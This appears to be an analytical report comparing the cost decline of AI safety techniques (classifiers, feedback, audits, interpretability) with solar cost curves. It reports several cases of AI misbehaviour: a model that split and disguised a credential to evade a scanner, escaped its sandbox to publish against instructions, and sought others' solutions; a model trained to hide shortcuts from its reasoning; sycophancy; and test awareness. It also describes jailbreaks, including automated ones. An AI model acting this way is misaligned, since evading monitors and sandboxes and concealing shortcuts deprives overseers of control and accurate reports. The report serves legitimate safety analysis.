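A classifier's performance depends on the people trying to beat it, who get better over time, so it has no equivalent of the standard test light used to measure a solar module's power. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the version with the small screening model, using automated tools and substantial effort. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported on an automated attacker it had built to test three generations of its biology classifiers. The attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took 24 to 48 hours where the bounty programs had taken weeks or months.

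Automated testing makes development cheaper, because a company can find weaknesses without waiting for a bounty program. But attackers with similar tools could also wear down a defense much faster. The developer would then have to keep paying to update the classifier, which turns the development term in the equation into a running cost. A solar firm that has learned to cut thinner wafers doesn't have an attacker trying to undo that improvement.

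The cost of breaking a safeguard might be a measure of its quality comparable to dollars per watt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) estimated this cost by running 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each of several companies' models. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one field. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the attacks were universal, at an average cost of $58 to find one. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 were, at $278 each. None were universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, so it is weak evidence about the most determined attackers. But it shows that models with similar abilities can differ greatly in protection, which a comparison of compute overhead alone would miss.

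The protected model also changed during the year, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old system to Claude Opus 4 for the two intermediate versions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the final one. Cunningham and colleagues think this hardly affects the security results, because the classifier provides most of the protection. But a probe reads the activations of one particular model, so developers have to train a new probe for every model they release.

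A more capable model can also make an old standard of protection inadequate. Fable 5 came out five months after the paper that reported a refusal rate of 0.05 percent. At launch it blocked nearly all biology questions, because Anthropic's tests had found that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company accepted many more wrong refusals because a missed attack could now do more harm, not because its screening technology had become worse.

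Better models can improve the safeguard too. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. This costs little because the conversation is still in the model's working memory. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the most urgent ones. The check comes after the answer, so it can alert reviewers but can't withhold that answer. Its accuracy should rise with each new model, without a separate classifier to train.

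## Which solar cost drivers have a counterpart in other AI safety techniques

Anthropic's misuse classifiers became cheaper mainly through research, with some help from better small models and faster software. To see whether the same holds elsewhere, this section examines the costs of three other techniques: the feedback companies use to train models, the audits they run before a release, and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. Prices for feedback are published. For audits, there are token counts and rough statements about staff time. There is almost no cost data for interpretability, although it probably depends more on skilled people than the other two do.

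### Feedback from people and from models

To make a chatbot helpful and harmless, companies pay people to compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced part of the human work by having a language model compare answers using 16 short written principles, one of which is to choose the answer that a wise and ethical person would more likely give. The model produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. People still supplied all 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness.

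Paid testers preferred the resulting chatbot to ones trained on human labels about harm, but the test favored the new method. Bai and colleagues told testers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, while the older human labels had tended to reward evasion. Correcting the human data would have required buying new labels. With written principles, developers can change a sentence and run the model again, which Bai and colleagues give as one of their reasons for the method.

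*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compares the prices (RLAIF is the same training with AI feedback). To label a pair of summaries, a model reads them twice, once in each order, because models tend to favor one position whatever the content. Each pass takes 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. At GPT-4's prices in 2023, $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written, a label cost

2 × (830 × $0.00003 + 61 × $0.00006) = $0.057

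Paying a person to label an example would cost 67 cents (304 words of reading at about 11 cents per 50 words), nearly 12 times as much as AI labeling. Human evaluators liked summaries from models trained on AI feedback and on human feedback equally often. They rated 88 percent of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, compared with 76 percent after human feedback. But the labels in the experiment came from Google's PaLM 2, while the cost estimate used GPT-4's price, so the cost and quality results are for different models. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeling.

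By 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, a far more capable model than GPT-4, cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, according to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). At those prices, the same label would cost 1.1 cents, down 98 percent from 67 cents. On a logarithmic scale, replacing the person with a model accounts for about 60 percent of the fall and cheaper computing for the other 40 percent.

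Human labels have not become cheaper. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated) puts the 2026 cost of a human label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. Human labels probably cost more than in 2023 because the questions are harder. Some research the textbook reviews gets the best results by sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a model.

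The cost of the human comparisons limits how far the total can fall. If people had written all 318,127 of the comparisons in *Constitutional AI* at the 2023 price, they would have cost about $213,000. Having a model write the harmlessness labels lowers the total to about $101,000. The later fall in computing prices lowers it only to about $93,000, because the human comparisons alone cost $91,000.

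Most new projects now start with AI feedback, but leading companies still regard their human data as a competitive advantage. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but share the same biases, which pass into the trained model. Developers have also used part of the savings for more elaborate feedback. They now often train with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model writes for each question and a judge model uses to check answers. One published rubric prompt for science questions specifies 7 to 20 criteria per question.

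### Audits that models carry out

An alignment audit tests whether a model will, for example, deceive a user, help with a harmful request or try to avoid being shut down. Researchers used to design each scenario, write the fake emails and software tools it needed, run the model, read the transcripts and add up the results by hand. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates every step after the scenario is designed. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to test whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. An auditor model then plays the user and invents the tools, and a judge model scores the transcript.

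Anthropic says that a researcher can test a hypothesis this way with minutes of hands-on effort. Those minutes presumably cover starting the test, and Anthropic gives no timed comparison with the manual method. A full run of more than 170 scenarios takes a few hours, according to *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool.

The largest saving is probably in reading transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 scenarios with two auditor models, producing 362 transcripts for each model tested. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would need about 60 hours to read them all for one model. If judge models score the transcripts, people can read only the worrying ones.

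Anthropic reports that it took only a few days to design and generate four sets of tests with Bloom, a companion tool that measures how often a single behavior occurs. Each set has 100 conversations, which the researchers ran three times on each of 16 models, for a total of 19,200. At an assumed 20 cents per conversation, the computing would cost about $3,800, roughly as much as a few days of a researcher's time. Staff time no longer makes up most of the cost of a large comparison, although it very likely did when researchers wrote the tests by hand.

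Published dollar figures are scarce. Meridian Labs describes the spending on a full run only as "non-trivial". *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that Petri uses an average of 717,000 tokens per run, compared with 422,000 for a simpler tool called SimpleAudit. At Opus 4.7's prices, 717,000 tokens would cost at most $18, and probably only a few dollars, because the auditor model rereads the conversation at every turn and input tokens are much cheaper than output tokens. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* gives dollar figures, but for using a model to check the questions in an AI benchmark instead of another model's behavior. That costs 40 to 80 cents per question, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 questions.

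People still do the work that determines how good an audit is. The Petri team spends most of its scenario-writing time thinking up behaviors and situations to test, and it revised the old scenarios by hand to make them more believable. For a related project, researchers at Anthropic manually filled a library with real system prompts, tool sets and codebases for the auditor model to copy. People also have to check the judge models. On 40 transcripts that the Bloom team had scored by hand, the correlation between the judge models' scores and the human scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.86.

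### The hours behind one explanation

Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of a model produce a given behavior. A well-known 2022 study explained how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* notes that the explanation included more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation covered over 1,500 channels, yet it left out the layers that process each word separately. Newer methods look for sparse circuits, which have few connections, and find explanations that are orders of magnitude simpler.

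*Circuit Tracing* replaces part of the model with a substitute that is easier to read and approximates the original's behavior, then graphs the steps that led from a prompt to an answer. Software draws the graph, but a person has to interpret it, and each graph describes one prompt.

Studies of this kind seldom report how many hours an explanation took, so the cost per behavior has to be assumed. If a specialist spent three hours on one graph at $100 an hour, explaining a single answer would cost $300, about 30,000 times as much as an AI label, which costs about a cent at 2026 prices. Explaining 500 answers would take 1,500 hours, most of a working year. Simpler circuits should reduce the hours, but by how much is unknown.

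AI agents can attempt the analysis themselves, but their success is hard to judge, because an explanation that an agent reproduces may have been in its training data. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that complex systems seldom reduce to simple mechanisms, and points out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule. If that is right, more research won't make explanations much cheaper, because many behaviors have no short explanation. In solar research, by contrast, a more efficient cell was always physically possible, and anyone could measure whether a laboratory had made one.

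### Matching the drivers

No published study appears to have fitted an experience curve to an AI safety technique. The closest established idea is the alignment tax, which the EA Forum, a discussion site, defines as the extra cost of aligning an AI system. Compute overhead is one part of that tax. The matches in the table are therefore untested interpretations of the classifier record and the cases above.

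| Solar driver | Counterpart in AI safety | Example | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion efficiency | Better methods | A probe cut the cost of classifiers about eightfold | Strong for classifiers, weak for interpretability |
| Silicon price | Price of computing | An AI label fell from 5.7 cents to 1.1 | Strong |
| Plant size | Fixed costs spread over many users | Many developers can use Petri's 181 scenarios | Moderate: sharing is clear, but its value in dollars is unknown |
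| Spillovers from other industries | Gains in general model capability | Larger models make better judges | Strong, but the gains can also raise costs |
| Yield | Fewer failed runs and wrong refusals | Classifiers refuse fewer harmless requests | Weak outside classifiers |
| Learning-by-doing | Revising tests after reading the results | Petri's rewritten scenarios | Weak |

Better methods are the easiest match for conversion efficiency, since they get more protection or information from the same computing. The classifier is still the best evidence, because its developers measured the cost at every stage. The benchmark audits are a smaller example. Each one reread between 100,000 and 600,000 stored tokens at a tenth of the usual price, so the reading cost 5 to 30 cents instead of 50 cents to $3. As with the probe, the saving comes from reusing work the model has already done, but AI companies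 built the storage feature for all their customers, so the safety field got it as a spillover. Using fewer tokens resembles using fewer grams of silicon per watt, but it isn't always an improvement. SimpleAudit's runs use 41 percent fewer tokens than Petri's, and nobody has shown that they find as many problems.

The price of computing resembles the price of silicon before the solar boom, because safety researchers buy tokens at the list price and probably buy too few to move it. But silicon was about 14 percent of the cost of a module in 2012, while computing is nearly the whole cost of an AI label. An 80 percent fall in the price of tokens cuts the cost of a label by about 80 percent, but the same fall in the silicon price would have cut the cost of a module by only about 11 percent. Cheaper tokens do very little to reduce the cost of interpretability if most of that cost is a specialist's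 time, and they leave a classifier's overhead unchanged as a percentage.

Spreading fixed costs should work better for software than it did for solar factories. In the MIT cost equation, doubling the size of a plant cuts plant costs per wafer by 17 percent. When twice as many users share a set of test scenarios, the fixed cost per user falls by half, because another copy costs almost nothing. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the British government's AI Security Institute uses it too. The circuit tracing method is also free to use, through a library described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), though each user still has to interpret the graphs. The cost of human feedback is harder to share. The textbook describes a contract of about $500,000 for six weeks of labels as a small one, and companies rarely share the data they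 buy. As of 2026, no open model came with fully public human preference data.

General progress in AI has made AI judges more reliable. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the smallest version of PaLM 2 still picked the answer in the same position 56 percent of the time after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, while the largest did so 18 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues also found that larger models were better at recognizing harmful answers. The textbook dates reliable AI judging to models of GPT-4's class. So the 60 percent of the fall in label cost that came from replacing people is due partly to the method and partly to companies building better models for other reasons. The models that need safeguards also become more capable. The Windows on Theory blog essay *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also been better aligned, but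 that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes.

Yield plausibly has a counterpart in other safety techniques, but the data are poor. Developers who buy labels throw away many of the early batches while they and the vendor work out what they want. If they pay $1 per label and discard 30 percent, each usable label costs $1.43. Audits also produce unusable tests, and Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises researchers to drop or rerun any test in which the auditor model failed or got stuck in a loop. But none of these sources tracks the failure rate over time, so we can't calculate how much money better yield has saved. Only the classifier papers report successive rates, and those are for wrong refusals.

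Learning-by-doing is even harder to identify. The Petri team improved its scenarios by reading transcripts and fixing whatever looked unrealistic, but under the MIT team's rule this work would probably count as research.

### When a technique stops working

A watt from a solar module made in 1985 is the same as a watt from a new one, so it makes sense to plot the cost per watt against the total watts ever made. Audits of successive AI models aren't necessarily equivalent, because the next model may recognize the test and behave better than it would in normal use. A clean result would then be weaker evidence of safety.

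Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used Petri to measure how realistic audits look to models. They showed each model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2 percent and GPT-5.5 1 percent. The decline isn't uniform, since Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it 14 percent of the time. Asking the question alerts the model that one transcript may be a test, so the results probably overstate what a model notices unprompted.

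Ahlqvist and colleagues then used more computing on each audit. At every turn, the auditor model drafted four messages and revised each twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. The copy then picked the most realistic version. This took about as much computing as extending an audit from 30 turns to 235.

| Model under test | Standard audit chosen as more realistic | With the extra computing |
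|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even with the extra computing, the audits of Opus 4.8 seemed less realistic than the standard audits of Sonnet 4.6. This is like paying several times as much for a solar panel that produces less. The more realistic audits also strayed from the behavior they were supposed to test, most of all for GPT-5.5, whose criticism mentioned the purpose of the test in only about 9 percent of cases.

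For coding tasks, the researchers also tried running the audit inside the software that programmers use with the model. This raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9 to 21 percent, but for Opus 4.8 only from 2 to 3 percent. Combining it with the extra computing worked better than either alone. Such methods can evidently recover some of the loss, and cheaper computing makes them affordable. But some of the progress in auditing goes into keeping up with the models, and a record of the cost per audit would not show this.

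Feedback goes out of date as well. Labels work best when they compare answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because each family of models writes differently, so a developer has to buy or generate much of its feedback again for each new family. Evaluations can also lose their value when their questions end up in the training data of later models, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for building Bloom to write new scenarios on every run. The 16 principles, the software and the ideas behind the scenarios remain useful. A solar firm also keeps its know-how, but unlike old feedback, the panels it has already sold go on producing power.

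The cost of bringing one new model up to a given standard of safety would be a closer equivalent to dollars per watt than dollars per label or dollars per audit. Those two fall quickly, but a developer has to pay for new labels and audits with each model. No one has published figures for the cost per model over time.

### Work that resembles installation

Installation costs fell more slowly than module costs because crews and permit offices did much of the work by hand, and their skills stayed local. Reading a circuit graph or judging a difficult answer is similar, because each new case takes about as much attention as the last and downloading the tool doesn't give someone a specialist's skill. Label prices are consistent with this, since a human label still costs at least 67 cents while the price of an AI label has fallen to about a cent.

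A better solar panel reduces an installer's hours per watt but doesn't install itself, while a better AI model can take over some of a safety researcher's work. Models took over harmlessness feedback from people in 2022 and a good part of auditing in 2025. Safety work that depends mostly on people's time, as installation does, may become more like module manufacture within a few years, and from then on its cost follows the price of computing.

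How far this can go depends on how many human checks the AI judge needs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of estimating how often a model fails when an AI judge does most of the scoring and people check a sample:

cost = (√(human price × A) + √(AI price × D))² / (standard error)²

Here A measures the uncertainty that comes from checking the judge against human labels, and D the uncertainty that comes from judging a limited number of answers. If people score everything, the cost is

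cost = human price × failure rate × (1 − failure rate) / (standard error)²

Suppose a model fails 10 percent of the time, a developer wants a standard error of one percentage point, and a human label costs $1. Scoring with people alone takes 900 labels, or $900. With an AI judge at 1 cent per answer, and illustrative values of 0.03 for A and 0.09 for D, the cost is $413. If the AI judge were free, the cost would still be $300, all of it for human labels. In this example, halving A by using a judge whose errors are easier to correct saves more than making the judge free, because it lowers the cost to $232 even at 1 cent per answer.

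## Whether deployment or research spending would do more for AI safety

A government that wants cheaper solar panels can subsidize purchases or fund research. Funding AI safety research clearly corresponds to the second policy. Purchase subsidies are harder to match, because "more deployment" could mean more use of AI, more use of safeguards, or more models trained with a safety technique.

### Three volumes

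AI use is the number of requests that people send to AI models. It can double without anyone running an extra safety check, so it is closer to electricity consumption than to panel sales. Safeguard use is the number of times a safeguard runs, such as the requests a classifier screens or the audits Petri carries out. The number of trained models is the number of times developers have applied a technique, such as training on written principles, and it is far smaller than the other two. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic's customers could choose from five current Claude models at the start of December 2026.

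Using a safeguard and training a model with a safety technique both resemble deploying solar panels, because each use or training run repeats the technique. Screening another billion requests may improve a classifier, but the developer learns little from it about how to train the next model. A developer that has trained 20 models with a technique gains only 5 percent more experience from training the twenty-first, however many people use that model.

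AI use matters indirectly because it reveals many failures. Most arguments for learning from deployment are about AI use, and a company could act on them while running few safeguards.

### What companies have learned from use

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has for years argued for learning from use. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this with the company's handling of GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. After two years of selling access to later models, OpenAI reported that deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

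A ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows how quickly deployment can expose a problem. The new version of GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable answers. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then added tests for flattery to its pre-launch checks.

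But more use would not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small share of its users, and they liked it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a trial on even 1 percent of them would have reached 5 million. The trial failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company overruled them. After the incident, OpenAI became more willing to let such doubts block a launch.

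A second case involved far fewer users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on a problem for very long periods. During limited use by employees, it did things the company's tests had not caught. In one task, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential to reach other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole credential.

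OpenAI suspended access, turned the incidents into new tests, and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. This is good evidence for realistic trials with close supervision, but poor evidence that a larger amount of deployment would help, since the lessons came from a small deployment that the company watched closely.

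Misuse by outsiders gives developers examples they would struggle to invent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to Russia, used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. In a separate analysis, Anthropic collected 13,873 observations of malicious activity and used what it learned to update its classifiers, though it can learn only from misuse it detects. The company doesn't publish how much its classifiers improve with each batch of cases, so nobody outside it can calculate a learning rate.

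Companies can also pay people to attack their safeguards. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 drew more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, and four teams shared $55,000 in prizes. The prize money came to about 18 cents a chat, or $15 for each hour the participants spent. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for biological jailbreaks permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Bounties add to safeguard use only with difficult cases, and they put the public at little risk. Developers probably learn more from one hour of a skilled attacker's work than from a million harmless requests.

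### Failures that more use does not fix

Wider use is good at exposing failures that are rare but easy to see. If a model makes an obvious mistake once in a million conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of showing it, while a billion conversations will show it about a thousand times. This is the best argument for wider use, but it holds only if someone recognizes the failure.

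An accident at Google shows what can happen when failures are hidden. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

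If the 26 percent is the increase in the number of shortcuts, a model that took 100 at the start would have taken 126 at the end. It would have mentioned 89 at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have recorded a 10 percent improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is fairly strong evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

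Google learned this by going back and analyzing an old run, not from deployment. The run was small and not part of any released model. If developers had used the same penalty on one model after another, they would have gained plenty of experience, but their record of success would have been misleading.

Cheng gives another example of something that deployment failed to reveal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which matters because developers read that reasoning to check on a model. Nobody knew about this ability when the model came out because the test that measures it did not exist yet.

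More AI use also creates more opportunities for harm. If each doubling of use cut failures per request by 18.4 percent, the learning rate for output in the main two-factor estimate for solar, twice as many requests at 81.6 percent of the old failure rate would still produce 63 percent more failures in total. The failure rate would have to halve with each doubling to keep the total constant. Solar manufacturers did not face this problem, because selling twice as many panels at a lower cost per panel was an improvement.

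Some of what developers learn from deployment comes from misuse that harms other people. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A developer can't wait for a few cases of the worst outcomes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, before improving its safeguards.

### Money and people in safety research

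AI safety research is small compared with the AI industry. Coefficient Giving, a major philanthropic funder, committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. According to Manifund, the figure for 2025 was $351 million. That is 0.4 percent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November 2026, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The British government's AISI has brought its international fund for alignment research to £27 million and announced the first 60 grants. AI companies' own safety budgets are probably larger than any of these, but the companies don't publish them.

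Roughly 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. At an assumed $500,000 each for salary and computing, they would cost $300 million a year. A single company can noticeably change the number of people in the field. Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier in the year. That is about a sixth of the 2025 total, though some will do security work that the headcount may not include.

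Funding is growing faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in one year, while the number of researchers took three years to double. In July 2026 it announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, nearly as much as it committed to the whole field in 2024. Some of the extra money surely pays for computing, which researchers need. But if experienced people are scarce, some of it will raise salaries or pay for weaker projects, and doubling the budget will produce less than twice the research.

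### AI systems as researchers

AI models could ease the shortage of people, and they already do parts of the work, such as Petri's audits and Anthropic's automated attacks on its own classifiers. In both cases a person chose the goal, and the attacker had a clear measure of success. Google's October safety report finds that some components of AI research more generally are also becoming automated, but people remain involved, and Google sees no significant acceleration of the whole process.

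OpenAI's long-running model shows both what such systems can do and why they are hard to rely on. The company had it work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It invented a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much the small model is adjusted at each step. The result was real, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one submitted by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

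OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which said to post them publicly. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the public internet, and then published its work. In the case of the split credential, it was trying to get other systems' solutions instead of solving the problem itself. An automated safety researcher that behaved this way could get an excellent score without producing any new knowledge, and someone would have to notice that it had.

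The difficulty of checking results therefore limits how much automated research can add. A classifier is easy to check, because anyone can count successful attacks and measure the computation. A claim that a model has no hidden aims is much harder to check, because a wrong answer may look the same as a right one. Critics doubt that the AI companies can solve this problem soon. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous" and thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is also skeptical of the companies, but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The two views are compatible if the remaining problems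 are the ones that are hard to check.

### An illustration with solar exponents

The two-factor curve that economists fitted to solar prices can show what extra use and extra research would each be worth:

C = C₀ Q^(−a) R^(−b)

Suppose the cost of protecting one request to a fixed standard is C = C₀Q^(−a)R^(−b), where C₀ is the cost today, Q is the total use of the safeguard so far and R is the stock of research behind it, with Q and R both equal to 1 today. Nobody has measured a or b for an AI safety technique, so the values here come from solar panels. In the main estimate by Kobos and colleagues, the cost of solar panels falls by 18.4 percent with each doubling of output and 14.3 percent with each doubling of research, which makes a about 0.293 and b about 0.223.

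Suppose use doubles every year whatever anyone does. After three years Q is 8, which lowers the cost by 46 percent. Now suppose someone pays today for an extra batch of use as large as all the use so far. Q jumps from 1 to 2, and the cost falls at once by 18.4 percent. But three years later Q is 9 instead of 8, and the cost is only 3.4 percent lower than it would have been without the extra batch.

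The result is different for research if its stock grows more slowly. If the stock doubles every three years, as the number of researchers did, a one-time doubling today makes it three times its original size after three years instead of twice, and the cost is 8.6 percent lower. The table shows how much each one-time doubling lowers the cost compared with doing nothing extra.

| What someone doubles today | At once | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
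|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use, which otherwise doubles every year | 18.4% | 11.2% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Research, which otherwise doubles every 3 years | 14.3% | 12.2% | 8.6% | 5.9% |
| Research, which otherwise doubles every year | 14.3% | 8.6% | 2.6% | 0.7% |

The growth rates matter more than the exponents. If the research stock doubles every three years, extra use would be the better choice after three years only if each doubling of use cut the cost by more than 41 percent, compared with ITRPV's 26 percent for solar. But if the research stock also doubles every year, as the recent growth in funding might suggest, research loses its advantage. If old research loses 10 percent of its value each year, as Kobos and colleagues assumed for solar, the 8.6 percent falls to 6.7 percent.

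The comparison also depends on what each doubling costs. The earlier classifier illustration assumed 10 billion requests and $10 million of development, both invented figures. Doubling that research would cost $10 million. Doubling safeguard use with 10 billion new requests, at 6.7 cents each to answer, would cost $670 million, unless customers paid for most of it. Applying the classifier to 10 billion existing unprotected requests would cost only about $17 million in computing and wrong refusals. So there is a good case for covering unprotected traffic, mainly because of the protection itself, but a company that already screens everything has no such traffic left.

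The curve also makes progress look smoother than it is. The switch to a probe cut the cost of Anthropic's classifier eightfold in one step, and attackers can push the cost back up. The equation shows which assumptions decide the answer, but it can't forecast the cost of a real safeguard.

### Demand created by rules and withheld releases

In solar, larger markets gave manufacturers a reason to pay for research, so subsidies for buyers also produced some of the innovation. An AI developer will likewise spend more on a safeguard if it can't sell its model without one. This demand can come from a law, customers or the developer's own decision.

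In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause gave Anthropic an incentive to improve them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the statement. Separately, the company decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, so that it can improve its security and alignment first.

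If a company can't release a model until its safeguards meet a standard, it gains revenue by meeting that standard sooner. If the model would earn $10 million a day (an invented figure), a classifier that is ready 30 days sooner is worth $300 million to the company, 30 times the development cost assumed in the illustration. This gives the company a strong reason to fund research, even if no one uses the safeguard more in the meantime. The incentive differs from a guaranteed price for solar electricity, which pays producers for every unit, because the company is rewarded only once, when the safeguard reaches the standard.

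The weakness is that the company sets the standard and loses money until it meets it, so it could either improve the classifier or decide that the old one is good enough. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to that of employees, which should make it harder to lower the standard quietly. The demand is also uneven. A misuse classifier has a fairly clear test to pass, but according to Cheng, Anthropic's public safety roadmap had no goal for alignment in November. Amodei says the company will extend the training delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory, but there is no published measure of satisfactory progress.

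Competition limits how long one company can hold back. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's smaller research projects continue. Both can be right, since a company can lose a good deal of business through a delay that doesn't slow the technology much. The benefit to safeguards depends on how much work gets done during the pause.

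Customers are a less reliable source of demand. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which job candidates and sometimes customers reward responsible practices, and competitors then copy them. The evidence is Amodei's own account of recruiting, which is plausible but comes from an interested party. Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors evidently did not object to it, though a single day's trading proves little. A larger problem is that a misuse classifier mostly benefits people who aren't customers. Customers have legitimate requests refused, as the biologists who used Claude Fable 5 found, and many would prefer a weaker safeguard.

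Laws can create demand for safety that doesn't depend on customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that began this debate, Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. The November essay proposes letting the government block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, because it would give companies a reason to build safer technology. Lifland's group prefers the limits on computing. It supports giving the government the power to block models, but expects disputes over its use, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to settle them.

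In Google's accident, the penalty reduced the failures that the developer could see and increased the ones it couldn't. A law that rewards companies for passing a fixed set of tests could do the same, especially as models get better at recognizing tests. Regulators would need to fund research on better tests while creating demand for safeguards, or companies will build safeguards to pass the old tests.

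Liability works without a test, because a company pays when its model causes harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside new rules, and says complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability can't do the job alone, partly because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets.

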